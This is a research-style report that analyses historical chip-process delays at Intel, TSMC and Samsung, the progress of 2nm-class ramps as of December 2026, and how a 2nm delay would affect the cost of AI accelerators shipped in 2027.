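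The schedule slipped a year at a time:

| When Intel spoke | Date for 10nm volume production or shipments |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Second half of 2016 |
| July 2015 | Second half of 2017 |
| Early 2018 | Small shipments begun, ramp later in 2018 |
| April 2018 | 2019 |

The original plan in this table may not have been Intel's first. Thurrott's *Intel and 10 nm* describes the chips as first announced for 2015, and IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips* also mentions an early estimate of 2015. Measured from that date, the delay was about four years. According to the blog arduinoa2z (2020), Intel put a revised version of the process into production in 2019, with significant improvements over the first version.

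When Intel announced the delay in July 2015, a forecaster would have recorded it as 12 months, but it ended up about three times as long. Companies usually announce the delay they expect if their current fix works, and Intel's first fixes didn't work.

Meanwhile, Intel kept refining 14nm. Burt (2015), in *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017*, reported that Intel had added a third 14nm processor, Kaby Lake, to fill the gap. More followed, which kept the 14nm factories busy when demand on them should have been falling. In September 2018, Intel acknowledged that supply was tight and announced another $1 billion for its 14nm sites. It prioritized server chips and expensive PC processors, so makers of cheap PCs suffered most.

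This is an example of how a late process can leave too many products competing for wafers on the one before it, as a late N2 could do to N3. Intel gave the scarce wafers to its most profitable products, which in today's market would be accelerators. Intel's choice suggests that less profitable chips would lose supply.

List prices for server chips stayed flat during the delay. Intel's top mainstream server processor in 2017 had 28 cores (independent processing units) and a list price of $10,009, and its 2019 successor had the same number of cores at the same price. Large customers paid less than the list price, but buyers lost out mainly because prices did not fall as they should have.

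The price fell because of a competitor. TSMC's 7nm process was already in volume production when Intel announced the 2018 delay, according to Electronic Design. In August 2019, AMD used that process for a 64-core server processor priced at $6,950, or $109 a core, compared with $357 a core for Intel's $10,009 chip. Six months later, Intel offered a 28-core chip with nearly the same specification as the $10,009 one for $3,950, though a server could hold only two of them. Intel made both chips on the same 14nm process, so it cut the price by 60% without a new one. This supports the view that profit margins matter more than manufacturing cost.

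Customers still switched slowly, because server buyers test a new processor for months and have software tuned to the old one. AMD's share of server processors rose from low single digits at the end of 2018 to roughly a tenth three years later. Intel's first mainstream 10nm server chips arrived in April 2021, well over a year after its 10nm laptop chips, because large dies need lower defect densities, and accelerator dies are even larger.

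A TSMC delay would leave buyers with fewer alternatives. AMD's customers benefited because a second foundry had a better process in full production. If N2 were late, designers would have to turn to Intel and Samsung, which have lower yields than TSMC.

### TSMC's N3

The table lists a slip of zero for N3, although the process disappointed customers in several ways. TSMC told shareholders in early 2020 that it would begin 3nm production in the second half of 2022 (Taipei Times, 2020). It held the opening ceremony on 29 December 2022, so it barely met the promise, as Ahmad (2023) remarked in *TSMC's 3-nm progress report*. The same ramp would have counted as late if the ceremony had taken place in January.

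Starting production near the end of the year also delayed the first deliveries. According to 3DTested's *TSMC's First 3nm ICs in Q1 2023, 3nm Extended Node Incoming*, a modern wafer spends more than 100 days in the factory, and TSMC had already admitted that N3 was about four months behind the cadence of N7 and N5. SemiAnalysis calculated that N3 would ship two and a half years after N5. A forecaster expecting a new process every two years would have been six months too early, even though TSMC broke no promise.

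The delay was clearer in revenue. Wei had told analysts to expect the first N3 revenue in the first quarter of 2023, but TSMC reported no meaningful amount until the third. N3 brought in about $1.03 billion that quarter, or 6% of revenue, according to Kowatek's *3nm Production Node Accounts for 6% of Revenue*. N5 had earned a similar $0.97 billion in its first quarter of sales, but N3 wafers cost more, so TSMC probably shipped fewer of them. SemiAnalysis expected N3 to be TSMC's slowest ramp in years by number of wafers.

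The December 2022 start made little difference to most customers. Apple had reportedly reserved the entire initial supply, according to Ahmad. AnandTech's *TSMC's 3nm Journey* described the first version of the process, N3B, as complex and expensive to design for. TSMC planned volume production of the improved N3E for the fourth quarter of 2023, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Q3 Earnings*. Companies that waited for N3E therefore got 3nm chips about a year after the date in the table. Accelerator designers were among them, since no major AI chip used N3B.

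The longest delay was in profitability. In October 2014, TSMC's finance chief Lora Ho said that a new leading-edge process takes seven to eight quarters to reach the company's average gross margin, counted from the first quarter of volume shipments. By that rule, N3, which brought in its first real revenue in the third quarter of 2023, would have reached that margin in the second or third quarter of 2025. TSMC has instead given a date of the second half of 2026, 12 to 18 months later.

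Part of this gap comes from the rise in TSMC's average margin, which was only 50.5% when Ho spoke. Overseas fabs and price changes also affect the comparison. Still, TSMC, the most reliable foundry in the table, took over a year longer than usual to make normal profits on its last completed generation, a delay that could not be seen from the generation's start date.

### Samsung's 3nm

Samsung's 3nm process missed its original schedule, even though it was the first to produce chips with gate-all-around transistors and started nearly six months before TSMC's N3. Samsung had originally planned mass production for 2021, and had said in 2019 that the first customers would complete their designs in 2020. SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Foundry 3nm Gate All Around Process Node, 3GAE, Delayed* argued in June 2021 that those designs had not appeared, and gave 2024 as the most reasonable date for products.

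In April 2022, *Poor yields could delay mass production of Samsung's 3nm parts* (Ganti, 2022) relayed a Korean report that poor yields might delay the process again. Ten weeks later, Samsung announced that production had started. The first customers were reportedly makers of cryptocurrency-mining chips, which are small and repetitive and can tolerate many defects.

Two years on, Samsung still couldn't make a 3nm phone processor in quantity. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 3nm Yield Reportedly Below 20%, Struggling for Mass Production* (2024), citing Korean media, put yields on the Exynos 2500 at slightly below 20% in June 2024, up from single digits early that year. Samsung replied that its 3nm yields and performance were stable, according to Sohail's *Samsung Assures That Its 3nm GAA Process Has Stable Yields And Performance*, which also reported that the company was mass-producing a watch chip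 on the process.

Both statements may have been true, because yield falls as chips get larger. Under the yield formula for random defects, a 20% yield on a 1 cm² phone chip means about 1.6 defects per cm². A watch chip a quarter of that size would then have a yield of 67%, but only about one in 390,000 AI dies of 8 cm² would have no defects. The average AI die would have 13, too many to fix by switching off broken units, so a process that is usable for watch chips can still be unusable for accelerators.

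In November 2024, Gizmochina reported leaked yields of 50 to 60% for the first version of Samsung's 3nm process, against a target of 70%. Product launches are firmer evidence. The Exynos 2500 became the first smartphone chip made on Samsung's 3nm in the summer of 2025, in a folding phone, according to TechInsights' *Samsung Foundry Challenges Limit Exynos 2500 to Flip 7* (2025). That was three years after Samsung started production and almost two years after the first phone with a chip made on TSMC's N3. A forecast based only on the start of volume production would have ranked Samsung ahead of TSMC.

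### How the milestone changes the answer

The three cases are a reason to count the slips again using later milestones. Companies rarely promise a date for the first product, so the product row in the next table measures delay from ten months after the promised start of production. Ten months is about the longest normal gap in the record between the start of production and the first product. By that measure, Samsung's first 3nm phone chip was more than two and a half years late. The last row adds N3, using Ho's rule.

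| Milestone | TSMC | All completed ramps | Including cancelled processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of production, counting 28nm from risk production | 0 of 8 | 2 of 15 (13%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Start of volume production | 1 of 8 | 3 of 15 (20%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| First mass-market product | 1 of 8 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| Normal yield or profit | at least 2 of 8 | at least 5 of 15 (33%) | at least 7 of 17 (41%) |

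The share of late ramps roughly doubles from the top row to the bottom row. The figures in the bottom row are minimums because foundries seldom publish yields or margins for individual processes.

TSMC's 40nm process could also count as a slipped ramp, although it doesn't appear in the slip column. The first wafers came out as planned and the process passed product qualification in October 2008, according to CDRinfo's *TSMC Ramps 40nm Volume Production*. Customers then struggled with poor yields until the second half of 2009, up to a year after volume production began, which left graphics cards in short supply. Edwards (2010), in *TSMC on 40nm and 28nm yield issues*, reported that TSMC's research chief blamed a switch to immersion lithography, in which water sits between the lens and the wafer, and a new insulating material between the wires.

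Yields on a new process can improve quickly. TSMC's 20nm process accounted for 9% of wafer revenue in its first quarter of volume shipments and 21% in the next, which TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2014 called the fastest ramp in its history. But 20nm had started a month later than promised, or six months later if the start is taken to be high-volume production in mid-2014. N3 started on time but ramped slowly. In both cases, a forecaster relying on the start date would have misjudged supply a year later.

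### How far the base rates can be trusted

One of the eight TSMC ramps was at least 12 months late. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.3% to 53%, assuming each ramp had the same independent chance of being that late. The late ramp is also the second oldest, and whether it counts as late depends on what "initial production" meant in 2008. TSMC's six ramps since then have all started within about three months of the date it first promised, which suggests that the true rate for its start dates is near the bottom of that range.

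Pooling the companies enlarges the sample but makes the estimate worse. The combined rate of 20% is too high for TSMC, given its recent record, and far too low for Intel. Of Intel's last three processes in the table, two had long delays and one was cancelled. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so forecasts of the cost of computing should rely mainly on its own record rather than on a pooled rate raised mostly by Intel's problems.

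Intel's past delays may not reliably predict its future ones. A lack of EUV machines caused much of the trouble at 10nm, but Intel had them for Intel 4. It has also changed its leadership and strategy more than once. A forecast that assumes the odds of delay are the same for every Intel process would therefore be overconfident.

Leaving out cancelled processes removes some of the worst outcomes, but including them requires guessing how long a delay each one represents. Buyers of a cancelled process never receive the chips, but they may lose little if the foundry quickly moves them to a replacement, as Intel hoped to do with 18A. GlobalFoundries' customers moved to TSMC instead. Counting a cancellation as a delay of "12 months or more" is reasonable when estimating the probability of a serious delay, but it doesn't help estimate the average length.

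TSMC has already started volume production of N2, so its good record on start dates is little help in judging the remaining risks. Yields on large dies, the number of wafers and the cost of each chip could still go wrong by the end of 2027, and these are the parts of a ramp for which there is the least evidence from past ramps. The cases from 40nm, N3 and Samsung's 3nm are a better guide to those risks than TSMC's record of starting on time.

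## Where the 2nm and 18A ramps stand in December 2026

TSMC, Intel and Samsung have all begun volume production on their 2nm-class processes (N2, 18A and SF2), so the start of production can no longer slip by another 12 to 18 months. Output and large-die yields could still rise more slowly than planned, wafer costs could stay higher, and improved versions such as N2P and A16 could arrive late. Only some of these setbacks can affect the supply of accelerators by the end of 2027.

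### N2's start and its growth since

In 2022 TSMC promised N2 production for 2025. The press later reported that the process would slip to 2026, but TSMC kept to a target of the second half of 2025. In mid-October 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed Wei's statement that volume production would begin by the end of the quarter. Production began on that schedule, so N2 met the date TSMC set in 2022.

N2's growth since launch is better evidence than its on-time start, because N3 also started on time and then ramped slowly. N2 supplied 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. TSMC's total revenue, which includes packaging and other services, was $40.2 billion and $46.7 billion in those quarters, so N2 brought in a little less than $1.2 billion and then $3.7 billion.

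TSMC earned about $1.03 billion from N3 in the third quarter after the one in which N3 started, so N2 revenue has been up to 3.6 times as high at the same stage. Part of the difference comes from N2's higher price. If an N2 wafer sells for $30,000 and an early N3 wafer sold for $20,000, TSMC sold about 125,000 N2 wafers in the quarter, 2.4 times the 52,000 N3 wafers it sold at the same stage.

TSMC does not publish N2's output in wafers. *20.000 Wafer pro Monat* (Niederste-Berg, 2026) estimated it at 20,000 a month in July 2026. As a rough check, TSMC's N2 revenue implies that it had sold at most 165,000 wafers by the end of September, at $30,000 each. If output had risen steadily from zero in October 2025 to 20,000 a month in July and kept rising at the same rate, TSMC would have made about 160,000 by then. The estimate is therefore plausible, though probably a little low, since TSMC also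 had unsold wafers in stock.

TSMC's inventory rose from 80 to 87 days in the second quarter, which the company attributed mainly to N2. It fell to 82 days in the third quarter as TSMC shipped more wafers. TSMC was therefore making more N2 silicon in the spring than N2's 3% share of revenue suggested.

There is less evidence on yield, and TSMC has given no figure. According to TechNode, TSMC said in April 2026 that N2's yields were improving faster than N3's had, and that five 2nm fabs would ramp during the year. The comparison with N3 does not distinguish between phone chips and large AI dies.

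Wei expects the N2 family's annual capacity to more than double in 2027. The supply of manufacturing equipment is one risk to that plan. In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. By October, its finance chief, Wendell Huang, was calling equipment supply tight, but he said TSMC had planned its purchases with suppliers well in advance, according to 张.

### What N2 costs TSMC

TSMC's forecast that N2 would take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin in the second half of 2026 allows an estimate of N2's own margin. The drag is N2's share of revenue multiplied by the gap between N2's margin and everyone else's:

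drag = N2's share × (margin on other work − margin on N2)

If N2 averages a tenth of TSMC's revenue over the half-year, its drag of 3 to 4 percentage points on the company's overall margin means that N2's margin is 30 to 40 points below the margin on TSMC's other work. The overall margin is about 66%, so the margin is about 70% on other work and 30 to 40% on N2. An N2 wafer that sells for $30,000 then costs TSMC $18,000 to $21,000 to make, compared with about $9,000 if it had the same margin as other work.

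The one-tenth share is an assumption, based on 8% in the third quarter and a rapid ramp in the fourth. A higher share would mean a smaller gap. Either way, N2 is still far from normal cost, even without a delay in its ramp. 张 reports a forecast margin of 66% for the fourth quarter, 0.4 points lower than in the third, with N2 and the overseas fabs both lowering it.

N2 will probably not reach a normal margin by the end of 2027, even without delays. It would get there in the first half of 2028 under Lora Ho's rule of seven to eight quarters, counted from the second quarter of 2026, or in the middle of 2029 if it takes as long as N3 did. A cost forecast that assumes N2 is fully mature in December 2027 is therefore too optimistic.

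TSMC's customers pay the wafer price, so N2's extra production cost comes out of TSMC's profit rather than directly from accelerator buyers. If N2's costs stayed high for another year, TSMC's shareholders would lose first. Customers would pay more only if TSMC raised wafer prices in response, and a 20% rise adds little to the price of an accelerator.

### N2P and A16

TSMC said at a forum in Munich in November 2026 that it expected most customers to stay on N2P, move to a final refinement called N2U in 2028, and then go to A14, according to a ComputerBase report relayed by 张. In October 2025 Wei had promised N2P for the second half of 2026. In his prepared remarks a year later, he discussed the N2 family as a whole and gave no separate start date for N2P.

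A16 adds backside power delivery to N2P. Its reported dates seem to conflict:

| Date of report | Timing given for A16 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Volume production in the second half of 2026 |
| April 2026 | Ready in 2026, volume production in 2027 |
| August 2026 | Production in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Late November 2026 | Volume production from around the end of 2026, first chips about a year later |
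| Early December 2026 | Launch in 2027 |

Much of the conflict comes from treating different milestones as the same. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) described the April change as a slip from 2026 to 2027. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, replied that the process would be ready in 2026 as planned and that the date of volume production depended on customers. The word "launch" in Design & Reuse's *TSMC outlines advanced process roadmap through 2029* could refer to either production or products.

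A foundry has an obvious reason to blame its customers' schedules for a later date, but Zhang's account has some support. 李's *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* cites a DigiTimes report, based on unnamed industry sources, that TSMC had finished developing and validating A16 by August.

Accounts also differ on how much design work A16 requires. 李 writes that TSMC kept changes to the front of the chip small, so customers may not need to rework their designs much. 张 reports that the process takes extra design effort and mainly benefits large, high-power chips, which leaves AI companies as its only real customers so far. If 张 is right, a single chip designer's schedule could determine when A16 ramps.

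A16 production will be at most a few months later than TSMC first promised if it starts around the end of 2026, and up to a year later if it starts late in 2027. The difference hardly matters for the cost of computing at the end of 2027, because even on the earliest schedule the first A16 chips arrive around then.

### Intel's 18A

In its July 2021 roadmap, Intel promised 18A for early 2025. The next year it moved the date up to the second half of 2024, but it missed both dates. In October 2025 Intel said that its new Arizona fab was making 18A chips and would reach high volume by the end of the year. The first product, a laptop processor called Panther Lake, went on sale in January 2026.

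First production therefore slipped six to nine months from the original promise, or about a year from the more ambitious date. Separately, Intel had planned to launch Clearwater Forest, its 18A server processor, in 2025, but early that year it postponed the launch to the first half of 2026.

18A is taking longer to reach a normal production cost. In October 2025 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, told analysts that 18A's yields were good enough to supply customers but too low to earn a proper margin. He expected yields to reach the level needed for Intel's cost target by the end of 2026 and an industry-standard level in 2027. Intel never published an original date for reaching normal cost, so the delay can't be measured against one. In 2021, though, it promised 18A for early 2025. On Zinsner's forecast, yields will meet the cost target almost two years after that date and the industry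 standard two to three years after it.

Intel's October 2026 results showed progress. The company had reportedly cut the cost of making 18A chips by 40%, and its foundry business lost $1.9 billion in the quarter, down from $2.3 billion a year earlier. The loss is a rough measure of 18A because it also reflects older factories and the development of Intel's next process.

If higher yields had produced the whole 40% saving, the share of working dies would have risen by two-thirds (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67), for instance from 40% to 67%. For a 1 cm² die, the yield formula implies that defects would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.4 per cm². A process with 0.4 defects per cm² can supply laptop chips, but only about 4% of 8 cm² dies would be free of defects. Some of the saving probably came from faster production and cheaper materials, in which case yields improved by less.

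So far Intel uses 18A mainly for its own processors. The process would have a more direct role in AI computing if outside customers used it. In July 2026 a Morgan Stanley analyst told Wei that several American companies were talking to Intel and Samsung. Wei replied, according to TSMC, that a customer needs about five years to learn a foundry's process, build test chips and wait for capacity.

Wei was talking about his competitors, and five years is probably too high an estimate for a customer whose engineers have already worked with 18A's design tools. But even if it took only two years, a company that signed its first 18A contract in late 2026 wouldn't get its chips until the end of 2028.

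### Samsung's SF2 and the Taylor fab

Samsung promised in 2021 to start 2nm production in 2025, and it met that date with the Exynos 2600, a phone processor. Around the end of 2025, the Korean press reported a yield of 50 to 60% for SF2, Samsung's 2nm process. That would be a large improvement on the company's first 3nm chips at the same age, but the figure is for a small die. If 55% of 1 cm² dies work, an 8 cm² AI accelerator die would average almost five defects, which is still too many.

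Samsung's delay is in opening its factory in Taylor, Texas. When Samsung announced the fab in November 2021, it planned to open it in the second half of 2024. It later moved the start to 2026, at least a year late, and changed the planned process from 4nm to 2nm. The delay was partly caused by a lack of customers, which ended in July 2025 when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips to be made there.

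A fab that begins production in 2026 normally needs one to two more years to reach full output, if Wei's figure for TSMC's fabs is a fair guide. Taylor could supply some chips in 2027, but a forecast should not assume it will replace wafers TSMC fails to deliver.

### The last wafers that count for 2027

A logic wafer finished in December 2027 will not add any computing capacity that year. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips ship ten weeks after the wafer is finished, which puts the cut-off for shipping in 2027 in October. At the slow end of its range, 14 weeks, the cut-off is in late September.

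Chips on a new process will probably take longer than average, because engineers have less experience with how the dies behave in a package. A prudent allowance for the lag is 16 weeks, which puts the cut-off in early September 2027.

A wafer spends more than 100 days in the fab, so TSMC has to start it by about the beginning of June to meet that cut-off. A production line that opens in July 2027 therefore adds nothing to that year's shipments. It would have to open in the spring to add much.

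Because of the same lag, accelerators that ship in 2027 contain dies from wafers finished between early September 2026 and early September 2027. Almost a quarter of that period had passed by 5 December 2026. Wafers already in the fabs on that date will come out by mid-March, which covers another quarter. So TSMC has finished or started about half of the wafers for these accelerators, or somewhat less if output keeps growing.

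### How much delay is still possible

N2 is already running, so a setback from now on could stop TSMC from adding lines, but the lines it has would keep producing. The shift formula doesn't reflect this, because in it a 12-month delay makes every chip arrive a year later.

The table gives a rough comparison of two setbacks, using a simple model and counting only wafers finished in time to ship in 2027. In the model, N2 capacity grows steadily from zero at the start of 2026 through the end of the year, and TSMC plans to keep adding lines at a steady rate that would bring total 2027 capacity to 2.5 times the 2026 total.

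| Planned growth in 2027 | Wafers lost if N2 had run a year late from the start | Wafers lost if expansion stops at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 78% | 11% |
| 3-fold | 80% | 20% |

Wei said only "more than double", so both growth rates are guesses, and capacity surely grew less smoothly in 2026 than the model assumes. If the figure were exactly double, the model would include no further growth for a delay to remove, because lines installed during 2026 would run for all of 2027. An 18-month stop would reduce 2027 shipments no more than a 12-month one, because the cut-off comes after about eight months in either case.

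This also lowers the estimate of how much a late N2 would worsen the shortage at 3nm. Demand for N3 would rise by 23% if TSMC lost as many N2 wafers as it was selling in the autumn of 2026, but existing lines would have to fail for that to happen. If expansion only stopped, moving the lost chips to N3 would raise demand by 4 to 8%, assuming TSMC had planned to make one N2 wafer for every three N3 wafers in 2027.

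Yield improvements could still come a year late. If N2's defect density was meant to fall from 0.3 to 0.1 per cm² in time for the AI chips of 2027 but stayed at 0.3, each wafer would produce 18% fewer phone chips of 1 cm² than planned, and 40% fewer AI dies of 8 cm² even if each die could tolerate two defects. TSMC's revenue might look normal despite the shortfall in accelerators, because TSMC sells wafers and customers would still want all of them.

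Nothing published so far suggests that TSMC has such a problem. The risk matters because the problem would show up late in published figures and would affect accelerators most.

The remaining milestones, with dates as they stood in early December 2026, would respond to a slip as follows:

| Milestone | Expected date | Date after a slip of 12 to 18 months | Effect on AI chips shipped in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
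| N2 family more than doubles its annual capacity | 2027 | 2028 to mid-2029 | 11 to 20% fewer N2 wafers in the model above |
| N2 yields mature on large dies | No public date | Unknown | Up to 40% fewer large N2 dies |
| N2P volume production | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2027 to first half of 2028 | Most N2P chips miss the cut-off |
| A16 volume production | End of 2026 or during 2027 | End of 2027 to mid-2029 | Almost none |
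| 18A reaches Intel's cost target | End of 2026 | End of 2027 to mid-2028 | Indirect, if Intel orders more from TSMC |
| 18A reaches industry-standard yield | 2027 | 2028 to mid-2029 | Little |
| Taylor begins production | 2026 | 2027 to mid-2028 | Little |
| A14 risk production | 2027 | 2028 to mid-2029 | None |

N2P is the only process in the table whose start date could still make a significant difference. If it slipped, a designer who had planned a 2027 chip on N2P would have to use plain N2, accept a slower chip and compete with everyone else for the same wafers. A full-year slip would be surprising, because only weeks of the promised period remain, N2 is running well and TSMC has a good record on start dates.

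A delay is more likely for 18A than for 2nm, but it would matter less for AI computing. Given its record, Intel could easily miss its yield goals by a year, which would mainly affect its own margins and its supply of laptop and server processors.

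## Which AI chips of 2027 depend on 2nm-class processes

A delay in a chip process directly raises the cost of AI computing only for buyers of chips made with that process. Few of the accelerators due to ship in volume in 2027 use a 2nm-class process. AMD's MI450 series is the only large family known to use one, and Nvidia, which dominates the market, will sell 3nm chips throughout the year.

### The accelerators of 2027

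The brackets in the second column show where the process comes from. "Assumed" means that the chip updates one whose process is known.

| Chip | Process | First shipments | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 3nm (analysts) | Autumn 2026 | Ramping quickly |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 3nm (assumed) | Planned for 2027 | Date of its new rack in dispute |
| AMD MI450 series | 2nm with some 3nm (AMD) | Third quarter of 2026 | Shipping in volume |
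| AMD MI500 series | 2nm (AMD) | Planned for 2027 | In development |
| Google TPU v7 | 3nm (analysts) | 2025 | In volume |
| Google's next TPUs | Unconfirmed, 3nm or 2nm | Volume expected in 2027 | Largest unknown in the table |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 3nm (Amazon) | December 2025 | In volume |
| Amazon Trainium4 | Unconfirmed | No firm date | In development |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 3nm (Microsoft) | January 2026 | In service |
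| OpenAI's chip with Broadcom | 3nm (press reports) | Planned for late 2026 | Host processors chosen |
| Meta MTIA | 5nm for the 2024 version (Meta), later ones unconfirmed | 2024 | Newer versions following |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 5nm, from TSMC (Intel) | 2024 | Shipping, with a small market share |
| Intel Crescent Island | Unconfirmed | Samples in late 2026 | Inference only |
| Intel Jaguar Shores | Unconfirmed | 2027 at the earliest | Few details published |

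Rubin matters most because of its volume. It brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, which is nearly a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue. Nvidia calls it the fastest product ramp in its history, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Nvidia's customers are therefore getting a new generation of chips without waiting for 2nm.

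Problems with Nvidia's new Kyber rack could delay Rubin Ultra even if foundries deliver its chips on time. Nvidia designed Rubin Ultra for Kyber, in which a large circuit board, the midplane, connects the computing trays. In July 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relayed a SemiAnalysis report that problems with the midplane had pushed the rack back to 2028 and that customers had rejected a stopgap design. Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). If SemiAnalysis is right, the midplane problems will delay more AI computing in 2027 than a late N2 could, though Nvidia may still sell some Rubin Ultra chips in its current rack.

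AMD confirmed that its MI450 accelerators and Venice server processors would use N2 (Campbell, *TSMC starts N2 volume production, starting its 2nm era*). The first of these accelerators, the MI455X, combines 2nm and 3nm dies in one package with 432 GB of HBM4 (ServerNews, *AMD представила Instinct MI455X*, 2026). AMD sells it in a rack of 72 called Helios. In July, AMD said Helios was in full production and would start shipping by the end of the third quarter (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that AMD shipped the MI455X in volume that quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle already had racks running.

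Intel's accelerators hardly affect the estimate, whatever process they use. The Tom's Hardware article *Intel's roadmaps examined* describes Crescent Island as a chip with 160 GB of low-power memory instead of HBM, designed for air-cooled servers. It calls a release of Jaguar Shores before 2027 very unlikely.

The chips that most need the newest processes are due after 2027. Nvidia's roadmap schedules its Feynman generation for 2028, and according to press reports, Feynman and a second OpenAI chip will use the A16 process. A delay to A16 would therefore mostly affect buyers in 2028 and 2029.

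### The share of spending on 2nm-class chips

Let s be the share of 2027 accelerator spending that would go to 2nm-class chips if there were no delays. Nobody publishes this figure, but company forecasts narrow it down.

*Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year to January 2028. Revenue for the current fiscal year should be about $420 billion, based on roughly $80 billion in the first quarter and Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the last. Growth of 75% would raise that to about $740 billion. If data centres keep their present 93% share, they will account for about $690 billion, almost none of it from 2nm-class chips.

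AMD's accelerator revenue takes a longer calculation to estimate. The company expects data-centre products to exceed 80% of its revenue in 2027, and server processor revenue to double, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026). AMD's other products brought in $4.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $19 billion a year. If their sales held steady and made up 20% of revenue in 2027, total revenue would be about $97 billion and data-centre revenue $77 billion. If their sales fell by a tenth, as they might because AMD is planning for a double-digit fall in PC shipments, data-centre revenue would be about $70 billion at the same 20% share.

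Those totals broadly fit the growth of more than 80% reported in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026), since AMD's 2026 revenue should be a little over $50 billion. AMD doesn't forecast the split between processors and accelerators, but if server processors bring in $30 to $40 billion, accelerators bring in roughly $30 to $45 billion.

Buyers may spend more than that on AMD systems, because other companies build and sell the racks. Kovar reports that AMD's customers plan about 3 gigawatts of deployments in 2027. Assuming each accelerator uses 3 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is a million accelerators, or about 13,900 racks. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the price of a rack at $5 to $5.5 million, so the racks would cost $69 to $76 billion. This range is better treated as a high estimate than a central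 one, because some of the deployments will probably slip into 2028 and the rack price includes processors and networking.

The remaining spending goes to chips that cloud and AI companies design for themselves. Both the estimate of $160 billion for 2027 and the share of it that goes to 2nm are based on judgement.

| Estimate | AMD's 2nm accelerators | Other 2nm-class accelerators | Total spending | s |
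|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $30 billion | None | $880 billion | 3% |
| Middle | $40 billion | $16 billion, a tenth of the companies' own chips | $890 billion | 6% |
| High | $75 billion | $53 billion, a third of the companies' own chips | $925 billion | 14% |

Doubling the $160 billion guess would only raise the middle value from 6.3% to 6.9%. Google's choice of process for its next TPUs matters more, and accounts for most of the $53 billion in the high case. Including Chinese accelerators in the totals would lower s, since none uses a 2nm-class process.

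The share, s, will be higher in the last quarter of 2027 than over the whole year, because the new chips will still be ramping up. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% to 72% in three quarters. If Google's next TPUs used 2nm and ramped up late in the year, s could reach 20% in that quarter.

### The exposure formula

Suppose a dollar buys one unit of performance from existing chips and r units from the new ones. Without a delay, buyers spend a share s of each dollar on new chips and the rest on existing ones, so an average dollar buys

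s × r + (1 − s) × 1 = 1 + s(r − 1)

If the new chips don't arrive and buyers put all their money into existing ones, the dollar buys 1. Dividing the first amount by the second gives:

cost ratio = 1 + s(r − 1)

With s = 10% and r = 1.5, the delay raises the cost of computing by 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. With s = 20% and r = 2, it raises the cost by 20%. The table gives the increase for other values.

| s | r = 1.3 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
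|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 6% | 1.8% | 3% | 6% |
| 14% | 4.2% | 7% | 14% |
| 20% | 6% | 10% | 20% |

The right value of r is hard to settle because it depends on what the buyer can get instead of the delayed chip. It is 1.3 if the buyer loses only the gain from N3E to N2. It would be higher for a buyer who had to use the previous generation of chip, since a whole generation improves more than that. Blackwell's first version, for example, had 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar. But a company that can't get an MI455X can try to buy Rubin, a direct competitor, instead of AMD's previous chip. If the MI455X and Rubin offered the same performance per dollar, r would be 1 and the delay would cost that buyer nothing, as long as Nvidia had Rubins to sell.

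The formula's weak point is its assumption that existing chips stay available at the same price, which is doubtful in a shortage. Competition for 3nm wafers would separately raise prices.

In another respect, the formula overstates the increase, because it assumes that every 2nm-class chip is missing from the market, although N2 is already in production. If a setback removed a fifth of these chips, the increase in the middle case with r = 1.5 would be about 0.6%, not 3%.

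Even a fifth may be too much, because accelerators need few N2 wafers. If each MI455X contained 8 to 16 cm² of 2nm silicon, a million of them would take 26,000 to 53,000 wafers at 60% yield. TSMC sold about 125,000 N2 wafers in the third quarter of 2026 alone. AMD could protect its accelerators from a modest shortfall by making fewer PC processors. It would have a harder time if N2's defect density stopped falling.

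Individual buyers would also differ widely from the average. For a company that had planned to spend half its budget on the MI455X, s is 50%, and at r = 1.5 its computing would cost 25% more. A company that buys only from Nvidia would be affected only if the delay changed the supply of 3nm chips.

### Server processors

Accelerators need central processors (CPUs) to feed them data and run the rest of the software, and AI agents have added to that work. An agent that writes a program or searches the web calls a language model on an accelerator, but it runs the program and opens the pages on a CPU. In July 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei described a resurgence in the role of CPUs in AI data centres, which adds to the demand for silicon from accelerators. Kovar reports that AMD's sales of server processors to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled in the third quarter.

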